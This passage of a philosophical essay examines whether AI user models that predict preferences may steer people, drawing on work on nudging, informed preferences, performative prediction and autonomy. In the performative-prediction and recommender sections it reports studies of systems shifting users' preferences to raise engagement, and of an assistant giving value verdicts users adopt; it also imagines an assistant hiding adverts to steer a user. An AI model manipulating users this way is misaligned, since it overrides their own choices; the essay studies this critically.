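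*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people need help to make these requests well, because they often miss gaps and awkward cases when they describe their ideal feed. The researchers designed an interview that points these out, then used the answers to build feeds on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. Participants significantly preferred these feeds to ones built from descriptions that users had written without the interview. Ruth might ask for "nothing about school" without having considered whether she wants news of a teachers' strike. When the interviewer raises it, she may be deciding for the first time, in which case a system could not have found her answer in her records.

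Seeing what their requests have done also seems to matter to people. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built a system for writing Bluesky feeds and tested it with seven people, then an expanded version with ten others. Being able to check and repair the results affected participants' experience more than the number of controls did. These studies are very small, but their results are consistent with earlier research that *Bonsai* (2025) summarises, in which people were most willing to give feedback when it was easy and clearly changed something. *Bonsai* itself builds feeds from goals that users state in their own words. Social Media Today predicts that few people will bother with Instagram's controls, though it gives no data.

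### Railton's ideal adviser

Stated preferences, like revealed ones, can be mistaken because people lack facts. Sunstein's Choice Engine is meant to avoid this problem by predicting informed preferences. If Ruth were informed, she would know about the publisher's debts, and if she also reasoned well, she wouldn't sign a contract while angry.

The philosopher Peter Railton developed a careful version of this idea in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. He imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A second Lonnie, who had full and vivid knowledge of the first one's body and circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning, would want the first to drink clear fluids. On Railton's view, a person's good is what this idealised version of them would want the actual person to want.

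What the adviser wants for himself doesn't show what is good for the person he advises, because he already knows so much. A fully informed Ruth would have no reason to talk with a former teacher who now sells textbooks, since he could tell her nothing new, but she would want the actual Ruth to talk with him.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that anyone could be informed in the way this requires. To know what a life is like, the adviser would seemingly have to live it, or come very close to living it. She would have to do this for many lives and compare them, but knowing one could keep her from understanding another. Someone who had also been a cook and a gardener couldn't know what the monastery is like for the orphan who has never pictured anything else. Sobel considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and finally remembers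 them all at once, but he sees no reason to trust her judgement in that state. He adds that she might think of the actual person's limited life as we would think of our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that that person would be better off dead.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati asks why the actual person should listen to this adviser. What people notice and care about depends on their character, and so much information would probably change their character. If Ruth had lived through a thousand careers, she might regard her mother's illness as a small matter, and the actual Ruth could fairly answer that this is somebody else's opinion.

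Defenders of informed preferences can answer both critics by requiring much less information. Ruth's decision may depend on a few facts, such as the publisher's debts, the hours of driving, and what became of other teachers who made the move. She could learn these without living another life or becoming another person. In a later paper, *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati suggests a condition that would help decide how much information to require. Roughly, what someone would want for herself in some improved state bears on her good only if, when thinking normally and calmly, she would care what she would want in that state. Ruth might well care what she would want after reading the publisher's accounts, but not what she would want after a thousand careers.

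This weaker standard also makes the predictions testable. Nobody can observe a fully informed person, but researchers could give the publisher's accounts to a random half of a group of job-seekers and check how well a model had predicted their choices. In Ruth's case, though, the assistant could just tell her about the debts and let her decide. Predicting an informed preference is mainly useful when informing the person would take too long, as it might with 200 pages of pension terms.

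Even if Ruth were fully informed, she might take a job she expected to hate in order to help her mother. An informed-preference theory of her own good therefore also needs a way to set aside what she wants for other people.

### Whether there is a hidden preference to find

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenge a different assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent with stable preferences inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. These economists then try to "purify" the person's choices by subtracting the mistakes, and treat what is left as what the inner agent wanted. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden say that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent.

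*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives the example of Gretchen, who eats high-calorie lunches in her employer's cafeteria. She knows this and likes them a lot. The employer then moves the salads and fruit to where people see them first, and she starts eating those and likes them a lot too. She was not biased before or after the change, so correcting her choices for bias would not show which lunch she really prefers. A model meant to predict her hidden preference would still produce an answer, but nobody could show that the answer was wrong.

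However, many corrections don't require appealing to a hidden preference. If Ruth says she wants whichever car costs less over ten years, and picks the petrol car because she has done the sum wrong, her choice is a mistake by the standard she stated. To correct her, an adviser needs to know only what she said and how much petrol costs.

Sunstein also replies that Gretchen is not typical. Often a change in how options are presented affects people who are uninformed or biased, while the rest choose the same thing either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85 of every 100 employees who study their pension options choose the low-fee fund, whichever fund their employer first enrols them in, while employees who don't study the options stay in the fund they were given. The low-fee fund is then a reasonable guess at what the second group would choose if they looked into it. This inference is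 based on comparing real people and doesn't depend on an inner agent. But it assumes that the two groups want similar things. People who study their pensions may be older or have more to invest, and a fund that suits them could be wrong for someone who will need her money in three years.

Infante and his co-authors' criticism therefore matters more for some decisions than for others. It barely weakens the case for a Choice Engine that compares fees, but it could greatly weaken the case for one that advises on careers if Ruth has no settled ranking of evenings against income until something makes her form one.

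### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) proposes a test for steering people that seems to avoid these difficulties. A nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein compares a good nudge to a satnav, which may give the driver a better route than she would have found but leaves the choice of destination to her.

Sunstein thinks the test is easy to apply when people already had a clear preference. Luke, for example, has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but keeps forgetting, so he is glad when his doctor sends him text messages. The test also works for people who know they lack self-control, such as a smoker who wishes he had never started and is glad when horrible pictures on the packet make him quit. In Sunstein's preliminary survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent agreed that they had "any issue of self-control".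 This is weak support for nudging them, because the question began by telling them that many people have such an issue, and because someone can admit to eating too much without wanting anyone else to do something about it.

The test gives no clear answer when the nudge creates the preference. Suppose an employer enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she comes to prefer it. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have come to prefer that one. Either way she judges herself better off, so the employer can't use her judgement to choose between the plans. The same may be true of Ruth's career. The academics who got permanent posts and those who didn't were about equally happy later, and she might be glad of whichever job she ended up in.

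Sugden objects that the test works only for a narrow range of self-control problems, and that elsewhere it is "straightforwardly paternalistic". Sunstein accepts the label, but says he and Thaler meant the test to limit what paternalists may do, not to show that nudges aren't paternalistic. Even in Mary's case, the test rules out any plan she would end up disliking. He would choose between the remaining plans by looking directly at her welfare or at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

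A stricter version of the test would require people to approve of a nudge both beforehand and afterwards. Luke's text messages would pass. Ruth's assistant would fail if it hid the publisher's advertisement from her, because she wants to see such advertisements now, however glad she might later be that she had stayed in teaching. This test also guards against nudges that people approve of only because the nudges changed what they want.

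Using a prediction weakens either version. Luke can say that he is glad to get the messages. But if an engine steers Ruth because it predicts that she would be glad, it relies on a forecast of her judgement that nobody has yet checked with her. Its designers could correct this by asking her afterwards and counting how often she agreed.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

McCord's essay for Cosmos Institute objects that the Choice Engine sets the standard it uses to correct people. Before the engine can correct Ruth, somebody has to decide whether her wish for money now is a bias or a value, and how much information is enough. McCord argues that the engine necessarily makes these decisions, and so constructs "what she really wants". Ruth would come to fit the engine's model of rationality and mistake this for becoming more rational.

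Turning down the hybrid, which costs $3,000 more and saves $800 a year for ten years, makes financial sense only if she discounts future savings at more than about 23 per cent a year. If the designers treat any rate above 10 per cent as present bias, the engine will rank the hybrid first. But if she would have to put the extra $3,000 on a credit card at 30 per cent, the interest would start at $900 a year, more than the hybrid saves. And if she has no debts and simply cares more about this year than later ones, whether the engine treats her as biased depends on the cutoff the designers chose.

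McCord is right that no amount of data about Ruth would supply this standard, but he goes too far in saying that it must come from the engine. If a correction is purely factual, such as fixing a fuel price she got wrong, almost everyone would agree on the standard. Where people would disagree, the designers could ask Ruth to set the standard and have the engine work out what follows from it. She might tell the engine to take her impatience at face value or, like the smoker who wants to quit, to treat her impatience as a weakness. The engine could also show her how the ranking changes under each assumption.

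That defence depends on people using the choice they are given. If Instagram's users leave its controls alone, as Social Media Today expects, most car buyers would probably leave this setting alone too. The car they saw first would then depend on where the designers drew the line between a bias and a preference.

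## When the model changes the person it predicts

Companies build user models to act on their predictions, and acting on them can change the person. Tests of these models mostly treat the person as fixed. Suppose Ruth's assistant predicts that she will leave teaching, so it fills her morning summary with sales job openings and stories about teachers who quit. She resigns in June. The prediction was correct, but she might have stayed if the assistant had predicted that she would.

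Whether the assistant knew something about Ruth depends on what she would have done without its influence. Nobody can find that out for one person, but a company could find it out for a group by having the assistant ignore the model's predictions for a random half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 per cent of teachers resign each year and the model picks out 200 who seem likely to. The assistant acts on the prediction for 100 of them, chosen at random, and 60 resign. It ignores the prediction for the other 100, and 40 resign. The model was good at finding teachers likely to leave, but the assistant's influence caused about 20 of the 60 resignations in the first group.

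### Predictions that alter their own target

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge him a higher interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. They also give the example of recommendations, which shape people's preferences and so what people consume.

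Companies usually respond to changes in behaviour by retraining the model on newer data. Under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes to the model have only small effects on people, repeated retraining settles at a stable point. A stable model has the smallest average error on the behaviour that its own use produces:

*θ*ₛ = the *θ* that minimises E[loss(*Z*, *θ*)], where *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*ₛ)

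*θ* stands for a model's settings, *D*(*θ*ₛ) for how people behave while the company uses settings *θ*ₛ, *Z* for one example of that behaviour, and E for the average. Retraining a stable model produces the same model.

A model can change a person even if it starts out wrong about them. Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 measures how much Ruth likes videos about business, and her taste starts at 0.2. The system wrongly estimates it at 0.8 and keeps recommending videos to match. Each round of viewing moves her taste towards 0.8, closing 30 per cent of the remaining gap.

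| Round | System's estimate | Ruth's taste | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The error has fallen by about two-thirds, although the model hasn't changed. Retraining wouldn't expose the original mistake. If the company retrains after round 1, the new estimate is 0.38, the recommendations match Ruth's taste, and her taste stops moving. If it waits until round 3, the same thing happens at 0.59. In this example, her taste can stabilize at any value on the scale, so the company can't use that stability to infer where she started. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes stability in some self-fulfilling cases as "a vacuous guarantee of performance".

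Systems may reach stable points easily. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that keep learning from new data will converge to one. Checking predictions against outcomes may not reveal whether the model changed people, because *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still match them so well that no efficient computation could tell predicted outcomes from actual ones. To find out, the company would have to withhold the predictions from some people, as in the example of the 200 teachers.

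A company that cares only about accuracy may improve its predictions by exaggerating them. To adapt a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose that 70 per cent of a group of teachers would resign after hearing a forecast of 50 per cent, and that each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the resignation rate by 2 points. Repeated retraining settles at a forecast of 75 per cent, and 75 per cent then resign. If the forecast is 83 per cent, only about 77 per cent resign. Yet the average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188), because people are easier to predict when more of them do the same thing.

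### Steering people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied a similar incentive. If some tastes lead to more engagement than others, a system designed to increase long-term engagement can do so by moving people towards those tastes. The researchers used simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. These users all started with similar tastes. The simulation made users with certain other tastes choose less randomly, so a system could get more engagement from them.

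One recommender was optimized only for engagement with the next item, and another for engagement over the whole series of choices. The researchers then scored users' choices by three standards: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
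| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system looks best when judged by the preferences it helped to produce, but by the users' starting preferences, what they chose had slightly negative value. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company selling advertisements might disagree.

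These figures show only that the problem could arise, because the researchers designed the simulation so that the incentive to shift preferences would have an effect. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders shift real people's preferences. Their second and third standards are also crude, as they acknowledge. Someone who learns to like opera has moved away from her initial preferences, but few people would call that harm. A stream of random videos would also influence people.

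In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and others compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim at when it can change its users' preferences. They found that every one either allowed influence people might not want or was too cautious to be much use. The tastes Ruth had before she got an assistant can't serve as an uninfluenced standard, because they came partly from her parents, colleagues and television.

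### What people do when they hear that an AI has predicted them

Recommenders influence people by choosing what they see. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people also act differently just because they believe an AI has predicted their choice. The study used a version of Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have debated since 1969. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. A participant may take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has supposedly already predicted her choice, and Box B contains the $3 only if the AI predicted that she would take Box B alone. Her choice can't change what is in the box, so taking both always earns her a dollar more than taking only Box B.

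In fact no AI predicted anything in any of the four studies, which involved 1,305 people.

- Study 1 (200 people): 41 per cent gave up the sure dollar when an AI had supposedly made the prediction, against 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box.
- Study 2 (601 people): 45 per cent gave it up for an AI and 15.3 per cent for a random generator. Some participants first chatted with GPT-4.1, which asked about their attitude to risk and had instructions to finish by claiming to know what they would do next. This made no significant difference, and 42 per cent of them gave up the dollar.
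- Study 3 (303 people): participants imagined three situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer them a job, and has rejected them if it predicted they would go to interviews elsewhere. Across the three, 26.7 per cent made the equivalent sacrifice when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6 per cent when a human expert had, and 10.6 per cent when there was no prediction.
- Study 4 (201 people): participants played five rounds and saw the results. For half of them the AI always predicted both boxes, and for the rest it always predicted Box B alone. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent although its predictions never changed.

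Giving up the dollar can make sense to someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability *p*, she can expect 3*p* dollars from taking Box B alone and 4 − 3*p* from taking both, so taking Box B alone is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Participants in Study 2 thought the AI would be right about 62 or 63 per cent of the time, which is below that threshold. Those who gave up the dollar didn't expect the AI to be significantly more accurate than those who took both boxes did. They did score higher on knowledge of AI, so ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain their choice.

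The third study is harder to interpret. In the version of the job story without a prediction, nothing connects the offer with going to other interviews, so participants had no reason to decline an interview. The difference between 10.6 and 26.7 per cent could come from the company's rule as much as from any authority people give to AI. Human experts also had a larger effect, which suggests that AI has no special power here.

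Naito and Shirado call the rising accuracy in the fourth study self-fulfilling, but participants' ordinary learning could explain most of it. Accuracy rose significantly only where the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes. Those participants kept finding Box B empty and increasingly took the sure dollar as well, so anyone who saw only the AI's results would have thought it was getting to know them. By the last round, 69.4 per cent of them took both boxes, still fewer than the 84.7 per cent who did so in Study 2, when a random generator filled the box. Mentioning an AI therefore seems to have made this prediction less accurate at first, and experience then made up some of the difference.

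### Asking an assistant what to value

People also ask assistants directly what to think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used Claude models to classify the conversations, looking for users who might be forming false beliefs, handing over their value judgements to the assistant, or letting it decide what to do in matters that involve their values.

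In the classification of value judgements, a user who asks "tell me if I'm a good person" counts as a moderate case, and one who trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance counts as severe. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, which would be 10,000 to 100,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1 per cent of those about software development.

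In the moderate and severe conversations about values, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong, or what to think of a partner or relative. Claude often gave a definite verdict, such as calling the partner "toxic", and users rarely disagreed. Sharma and colleagues worry that a person may end up with judgements that don't fit her own values, though they don't regard deferring to someone as harmful in itself.

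They found no clear case of this, but their method could hardly have detected one, because it relied on users expressing regret in the same conversation, and a person who had adopted the assistant's values would have nothing to regret. They did find people who sent messages Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the moderate and severe cases received more approval than average. A company that relied on such ratings would therefore miss the problem and might train its assistant to make it worse.

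Suppose Ruth asks whether leaving her pupils would be selfish, and the assistant says yes. A week later she says she thinks so too, as her user model predicted. Unless she weighed the assistant's reasons for herself, the model has predicted an opinion that the assistant gave her.

### Discovering something or creating it

Influence is harder to separate from insight in the case of Ellie House, the Netflix viewer from the first section. According to The New World, she realised she was bisexual in her second year at university, several months after Netflix started recommending films and programmes with bisexual characters and lesbian storylines. The magazine's philosophy columnist writes that the videos didn't make her bisexual, and that the system had picked up hints she had missed.

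He is probably right about whom she was attracted to. It is less clear whether Netflix helped her realise it. She might have realised at the same time without it, or the programmes might have given her characters to compare herself with, so that she realised years earlier. Both explanations fit what happened. Knowing what she chose to watch before the recommendations began would help us judge what the system had detected, but we still couldn't tell whether it had made her realise sooner.

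*'Outed' by the algorithm* (University of Newcastle, 2026) reports interviews with 20 LGBTQ+ adults, several of whom felt that an algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did. Some found this validating and others found it frightening, especially when LGBTQ+ videos appeared on their screens in public. Participants said that TikTok quickly filled their feeds with LGBTQ+ material based on their likes, follows and viewing habits. A feed like that will show people a lot of this material after a moment's curiosity, whatever the reason for it. Because everyone interviewed was LGBTQ+, the study can't show how often the same thing happens to people who watch for a while and then lose interest.

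Xtra Magazine quotes the headline "TikTok made me (realize I was) gay", which describes a discovery, or an influence if the bracketed words are left out. It is usually more plausible that TikTok helped someone discover an attraction than that it caused one, but a person's understanding of herself can involve both discovery and influence.

Leuenberger's *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity* explains why, using the theory that people make themselves who they are partly by fitting facts about their lives into a story. Technology can add single facts to this story, such as a heart rate, or patterns, such as a personality type. It can discover these patterns and also define them, by grouping facts under a label. The story has to fit the facts, but the same facts usually fit several stories. People also use their stories as guides and try to bring about the futures they imagine. If Ruth's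 assistant labels her "a teacher on the way out", she may stop volunteering for school trips, which would make her behaviour fit the label better.

*Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) gives examples from existing products. Spotify tells users what kind of listener they are. A phone may set years of family Christmas photographs to sentimental music and leave out the angry faces, which suggests a loving family whether or not there was one. TikTok may respond to a passing interest in pottery with so many pottery videos that the user comes to see pottery as part of who she is, an effect Osler calls "narrative railroading". She thinks conversations with chatbots can help people explore who they are, but warns of "narrative deference" and of stories that become detached from reality.

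Such influence can be good for people. Osler cites Anna Bortolan's suggestion that digital records could help someone with depression keep a sense of who she is. A mood tracker might remind her that earlier low periods passed within a few weeks, which she finds hard to believe during one. But years of records showing that she was unhappy might also make it harder for her to think of herself as a happy person.

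### When a choice will change what a person values

Ruth's decision could change her values even if no software influenced her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that give a person an experience she couldn't have imagined and change what she cares about. Paul's examples include having a child and accepting an imaginary offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted the offer loves being a vampire, but they judge it by vampire values, which the person deciding doesn't have.

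Suppose a move into sales would change Ruth that much, though it may not. Suppose also that a perfect model could score each career by the values she has now and by those she would come to have.

| Values used | Teaching | Sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth's now | 7 | 4 |
| Ruth's after five more years of teaching | 7 | 3 |
| Ruth's after five years in sales | 2 | 9 |

By her present values she should stay. But whichever career she chooses, she will later be glad of it, so a forecast that she won't regret the move is correct but doesn't help her decide. She knows the first row better than anyone, and the model may predict the other two better than she can. Neither her self-knowledge nor the model's predictions can show which row should count, because that isn't a fact about her present state of mind or her future.

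In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values a person has at different times. If Ruth gives equal weight to her present values and the values she would develop in each career, teaching scores 7 and sales 6.5. If she gives her later values three-quarters of the weight, teaching still scores 7 but sales scores 7.75. Her choice then depends on the weights, which she can't get from a forecast. The calculation also assumes that a 9 from the later Ruth means as much as a 9 from the present one.

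Paul suggests that people should ask whether they want to find out what the new life, and the person they would become, are like. This leaves the decision with Ruth but doesn't help her much, since she might be curious about sales and still think she would have to give up too much. Her present values can sometimes settle the matter anyway. If she is sure she must not leave her mother alone at weekends, it makes no difference that she might stop caring about this after five years of travelling.

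The problem is most serious on a desire theory of well-being, because what Ruth wants will depend on which career she chooses. On a hedonist theory, an accurate enough forecast of her pleasure in each career could show which would be best for her, whatever she came to value.

### Acting on a predicted change of values

If people's values will change, an outsider might claim to be protecting the values a person will have later. The philosopher Paul Bou-Habib (2011) imagines someone who wants to enjoy her youth as much as possible, even if it makes her old age much worse. Suppose she saves nothing, but will probably think differently at 70. An outsider could argue that making her save protects the values she will probably have then.

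1. She has special authority over what she values now, but only a forecast of what she will value at 70, and people who have watched many others grow old may forecast it better.
2. At 70 she will bear the cost of her choices, when it is too late to change them.
3. Anyone who respects her present values because they are hers has the same reason to respect the values she will have at 70.
4. So it can be right to make her save, even if she is making no mistake by her present values.

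She would reject the values she acted on, which is different from ordinary regret. A person who loses a reasonable bet may wish he hadn't made it and still think his reasoning was sound. Supporters of the argument add that they can make it without calling her foolish or irrational. They also limit it to serious and lasting harm, so it wouldn't justify stopping her from getting a tattoo.

A user model that could predict changes in people's values would strengthen the first step. But the argument fits old age much better than it fits Ruth's career. The woman will turn 70 whether or not she saves, and her older self will have to live on what is left. Ruth will acquire a saleswoman's values only if she takes the job, and according to the scores above, she would then be content, so neither choice would give a later Ruth reason to complain.

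Later values can also be worse than earlier ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian who expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to do so, even if he asks. It would be odd to tell her to follow the older man's wishes because they came later. Supporters of intervention can reply that they would weigh both sets of values instead of always favouring the later one, but they then have to choose the weights, as Pettigrew does.

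Forecasts of such changes will also be wrong about some people. If 70 of every 100 young people who save nothing later change their outlook, forcing all 100 to save overrides the choice of the other 30 for the sake of values they will never hold. Those 30 at least get their money back when they are old, but Ruth could not get back the years she lost if someone kept her out of sales because of a wrong forecast.

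A company that can influence people's values could cause the agreement it predicts. If an assistant steered Ruth away from sales and then praised her teaching every week for five years, she might be glad she stayed in teaching. Her gladness would support the decision to steer her only if she would have felt the same without the praise.

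## Whether knowing better would justify steering people

If a model's judgments about what is good for Ruth were more accurate than her own, the premise that people know their own good best would be false in her case. That would remove one objection to steering her, but it would not show that anyone may do so.

Even for someone who cares only about results, better judgement is not enough to justify overruling people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant picks the better of two jobs for 80 of every 100 people, that people left alone pick it 70 times, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 38 cases, with the assistant right in 24 and the person right in 14, so overruling all 38 people produces ten more good decisions. But a woman who has to stay in teaching against her will may resent it and teach badly. If being overruled harms each of the 38 by more than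 about 26 per cent of the benefit of having the better job instead of the other, the overruling does more harm than good.

An assistant that overruled people only when it was very confident would do better, so this problem should shrink as models improve. Some philosophers raise objections that would apply even to a perfect model.

### Sovereignty over one's own life

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg compares a competent adult to a sovereign country. A neighbouring government might run the country's ports better, but it would have no right to take them over. Feinberg thinks adults have the same kind of authority over matters that mainly concern themselves. He does not base this authority on its good effects, so evidence that people use it badly doesn't count against it. He also thinks that even small intrusions violate it.

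The right protects only choices that are voluntary enough. Someone who acts on a false belief, or while drunk or terrified, may not be exercising sovereignty, and others may stop him at least until they find out whether he means it. Mill's example is a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary when the risk is grave or irreversible, but he doesn't expect anyone's choices to be perfectly voluntary.

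Feinberg's view allows a legitimate use for a user model, since it might detect that Ruth doesn't know about the publisher's debts. But a determined paternalist could exploit the view by counting too many choices as involuntary. If present bias made a choice involuntary, hardly anyone's choice of car would be protected from interference. Feinberg's view limits paternalism only if choices made from ordinary impatience and wishful thinking count as voluntary enough.

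Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes Fatima, who goes to loud concerts without earplugs although her doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing within a year. If a friend hid her car keys on the night of a concert, Fatima could accept everything the doctors say and still complain that the decision wasn't her friend's to make. The sovereignty view explains this complaint directly. Someone who cares only about results has to explain it another way, such as by her annoyance or the risk that her friend will be wrong next time.

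### Two ways of doing what someone wants

Groll (2012) argues in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* that people can do what someone wants, because he wants it, and still fail to respect his will. He compares two patients who need a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands the operation and refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl also refuses, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks, and believes in conspiracies about his doctor. Carl has never been competent, so there are no earlier instructions to follow.

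Carl's surrogate might decide against surgery because Carl resists it so strongly. Forcing it on him could traumatise him, and having some control over his life may be part of his good even though he isn't competent. His will then outweighs the other considerations, which Groll calls being "substantially decisive". Bob's will should be "structurally decisive", which means the doctor shouldn't weigh his good at all when she decides whether to operate. If she told Bob that she had decided against surgery because he didn't want it, he could reasonably object that the decision was his.

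The difference would affect how a company builds an assistant. Suppose it scores each of Ruth's options for how good it would be for her, and adds 10 points to whichever one she says she wants. Teaching scores 62 and sales scores 55. Ruth wants sales, so its score rises to 65 and she gets her way. If teaching had scored 70, she would not have. For her wish to settle the matter, the designers would have to let it decide the outcome regardless of the scores, and use the scores only to advise her.

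Groll also explains why better evidence weakens the case for one kind of deference but not the other. If I know that your claim is false, the fact that you made it gives me no reason to believe it. But even if I know that complying with your demand will do no good, I may still have a reason to comply, because the demand is yours to make. So a better source of information about Ruth's welfare can replace her if we defer to her only because she is a good source, but not if we defer because the job is hers to accept or refuse.

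Van Oosterum calls this the exclusionary strategy against paternalism and counts Groll and David Enoch among its defenders. On this view, a person's decision rules out certain reasons for interfering with her, rather than outweighing them. Its defenders have to explain who has the authority to make which demands, which is harder than it seems from Bob's case.

Groll himself raises a difficult case in which Eleanor, who owns a company, wants to ban trans fats from its cafeteria purely for her employees' good. They vote unanimously against the ban, without very good reasons, and she imposes it anyway. Many people would object, but few would if she had banned trans fats to save money, so the employees don't seem to have a right to trans fats. Similarly, users of a video service have no obvious right to any particular ranking, and the company may choose one for commercial reasons. By this reasoning,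 the company could still wrong them by choosing the same ranking for their own good after they had asked it not to. Some readers will take this as a sign that motive matters a great deal, while others will doubt the argument because the users see the same videos either way.

His account does better with hidden steering. In another of his cases, Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. Ernest would be furious if he knew, but he has never imagined that anyone might do this, so she isn't acting against any wish he has formed. Groll thinks she is still acting paternalistically, because she hasn't let his will settle the matter. An assistant that hid the publisher's advertisement from Ruth would put its designers in Sabina's position.

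### What a helpful nudge takes away

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) asks why nudges make people uneasy even when they work, hide nothing and leave every option open. He says the nudger's ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the unease remains when the nudger does know better.

Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say, and non-alienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments. If Enoch is breaking his diet and his son takes the dessert away, Enoch's life fits his commitments better, but he loses the final say.

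A nudge can leave both values intact but, according to Enoch, break the connection between them. He imagines someone who keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon, and a cafeteria owner who places the bacon away from eye level to help him. The customer can still take it, and when he doesn't, he acts as he deeply wants to. But hitting a target because of a lucky gust isn't the same achievement as hitting it through skill, and full autonomy similarly requires that a person lives by her commitments *because* she had the final say. Here, a good explanation of why the customer didn't take the bacon has to mention the owner.

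Enoch thinks the loss is larger when the nudge has a larger effect. Suppose 60 of 100 employees would join a pension plan if they had to sign up themselves. If automatic enrolment raises this to 65, only 5 of the 65 members are there because of the default. If it raises the number to 95, the default accounts for 35 of them. This is only a rough guide, because Enoch is interested in what best explains a choice and not just in what caused it. But it suggests that a company would increase the loss if it used a user model to find the nudge most likely to work on each person.

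Enoch allows that the benefits of a nudge may outweigh the loss, but he thinks every effective nudge involves some loss, even if people are told about it or arrange it for themselves. That goes too far in the case of the gambler who leaves his bank card at home. His own decision explains why he doesn't have the card, and therefore why he doesn't play, so the connection Enoch cares about seems to be in place. The same is true of Ruth if she asks her assistant to hide job advertisements for a month.

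### Judgement that develops only with use

In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, Mill gives a reason for leaving people alone that doesn't depend on their choosing well. He says that people exercise perception, judgement and moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". Someone who does something only because it is the custom gets no practice in working out what is best or in wanting it.

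In his Cosmos Institute essay, McCord turns this against Sunstein, who quotes the Mill of chapter 4 on what people know about themselves. A woman who accepts a Choice Engine's recommendation may get a better car than she would have found alone. If she accepts such recommendations for every important decision over ten years, however, she may lose the ability to judge them. She could still decline the engine's choice, but she would no longer be good at telling when to. McCord describes a ratchet:

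1. The engine outperforms her, so it makes sense for her to defer.
2. She defers, so she gets less practice.
3. With less practice she judges worse, so the engine outperforms her by more.

A company that measured her welfare after each decision would record only successes. McCord adds that a person used to deferring to a benevolent engine would find it hard to notice when a new owner starts to exploit her. He makes a similar point about the knowledge of time and place that Hayek described, which people create partly by trying things and living with the results. If software made the decisions, some of that knowledge would never exist. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's *On Liberalism*, finds a related tension between Sunstein's behavioural programme and his enthusiasm for Mill's "experiments of living".

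The ratchet is plausible, but McCord's evidence for it is about something else. He cites three studies from 2025.

- Bastani and colleagues found that school students who practised with ChatGPT did 48 per cent better on the practice problems, and 17 per cent worse in an exam without it.
- Becker and colleagues found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. McCord says they believed they were 24 per cent faster, though that was their forecast beforehand, and their estimate afterwards was 20 per cent.
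- Fernandes and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were worse at assessing how well they had done with its help.

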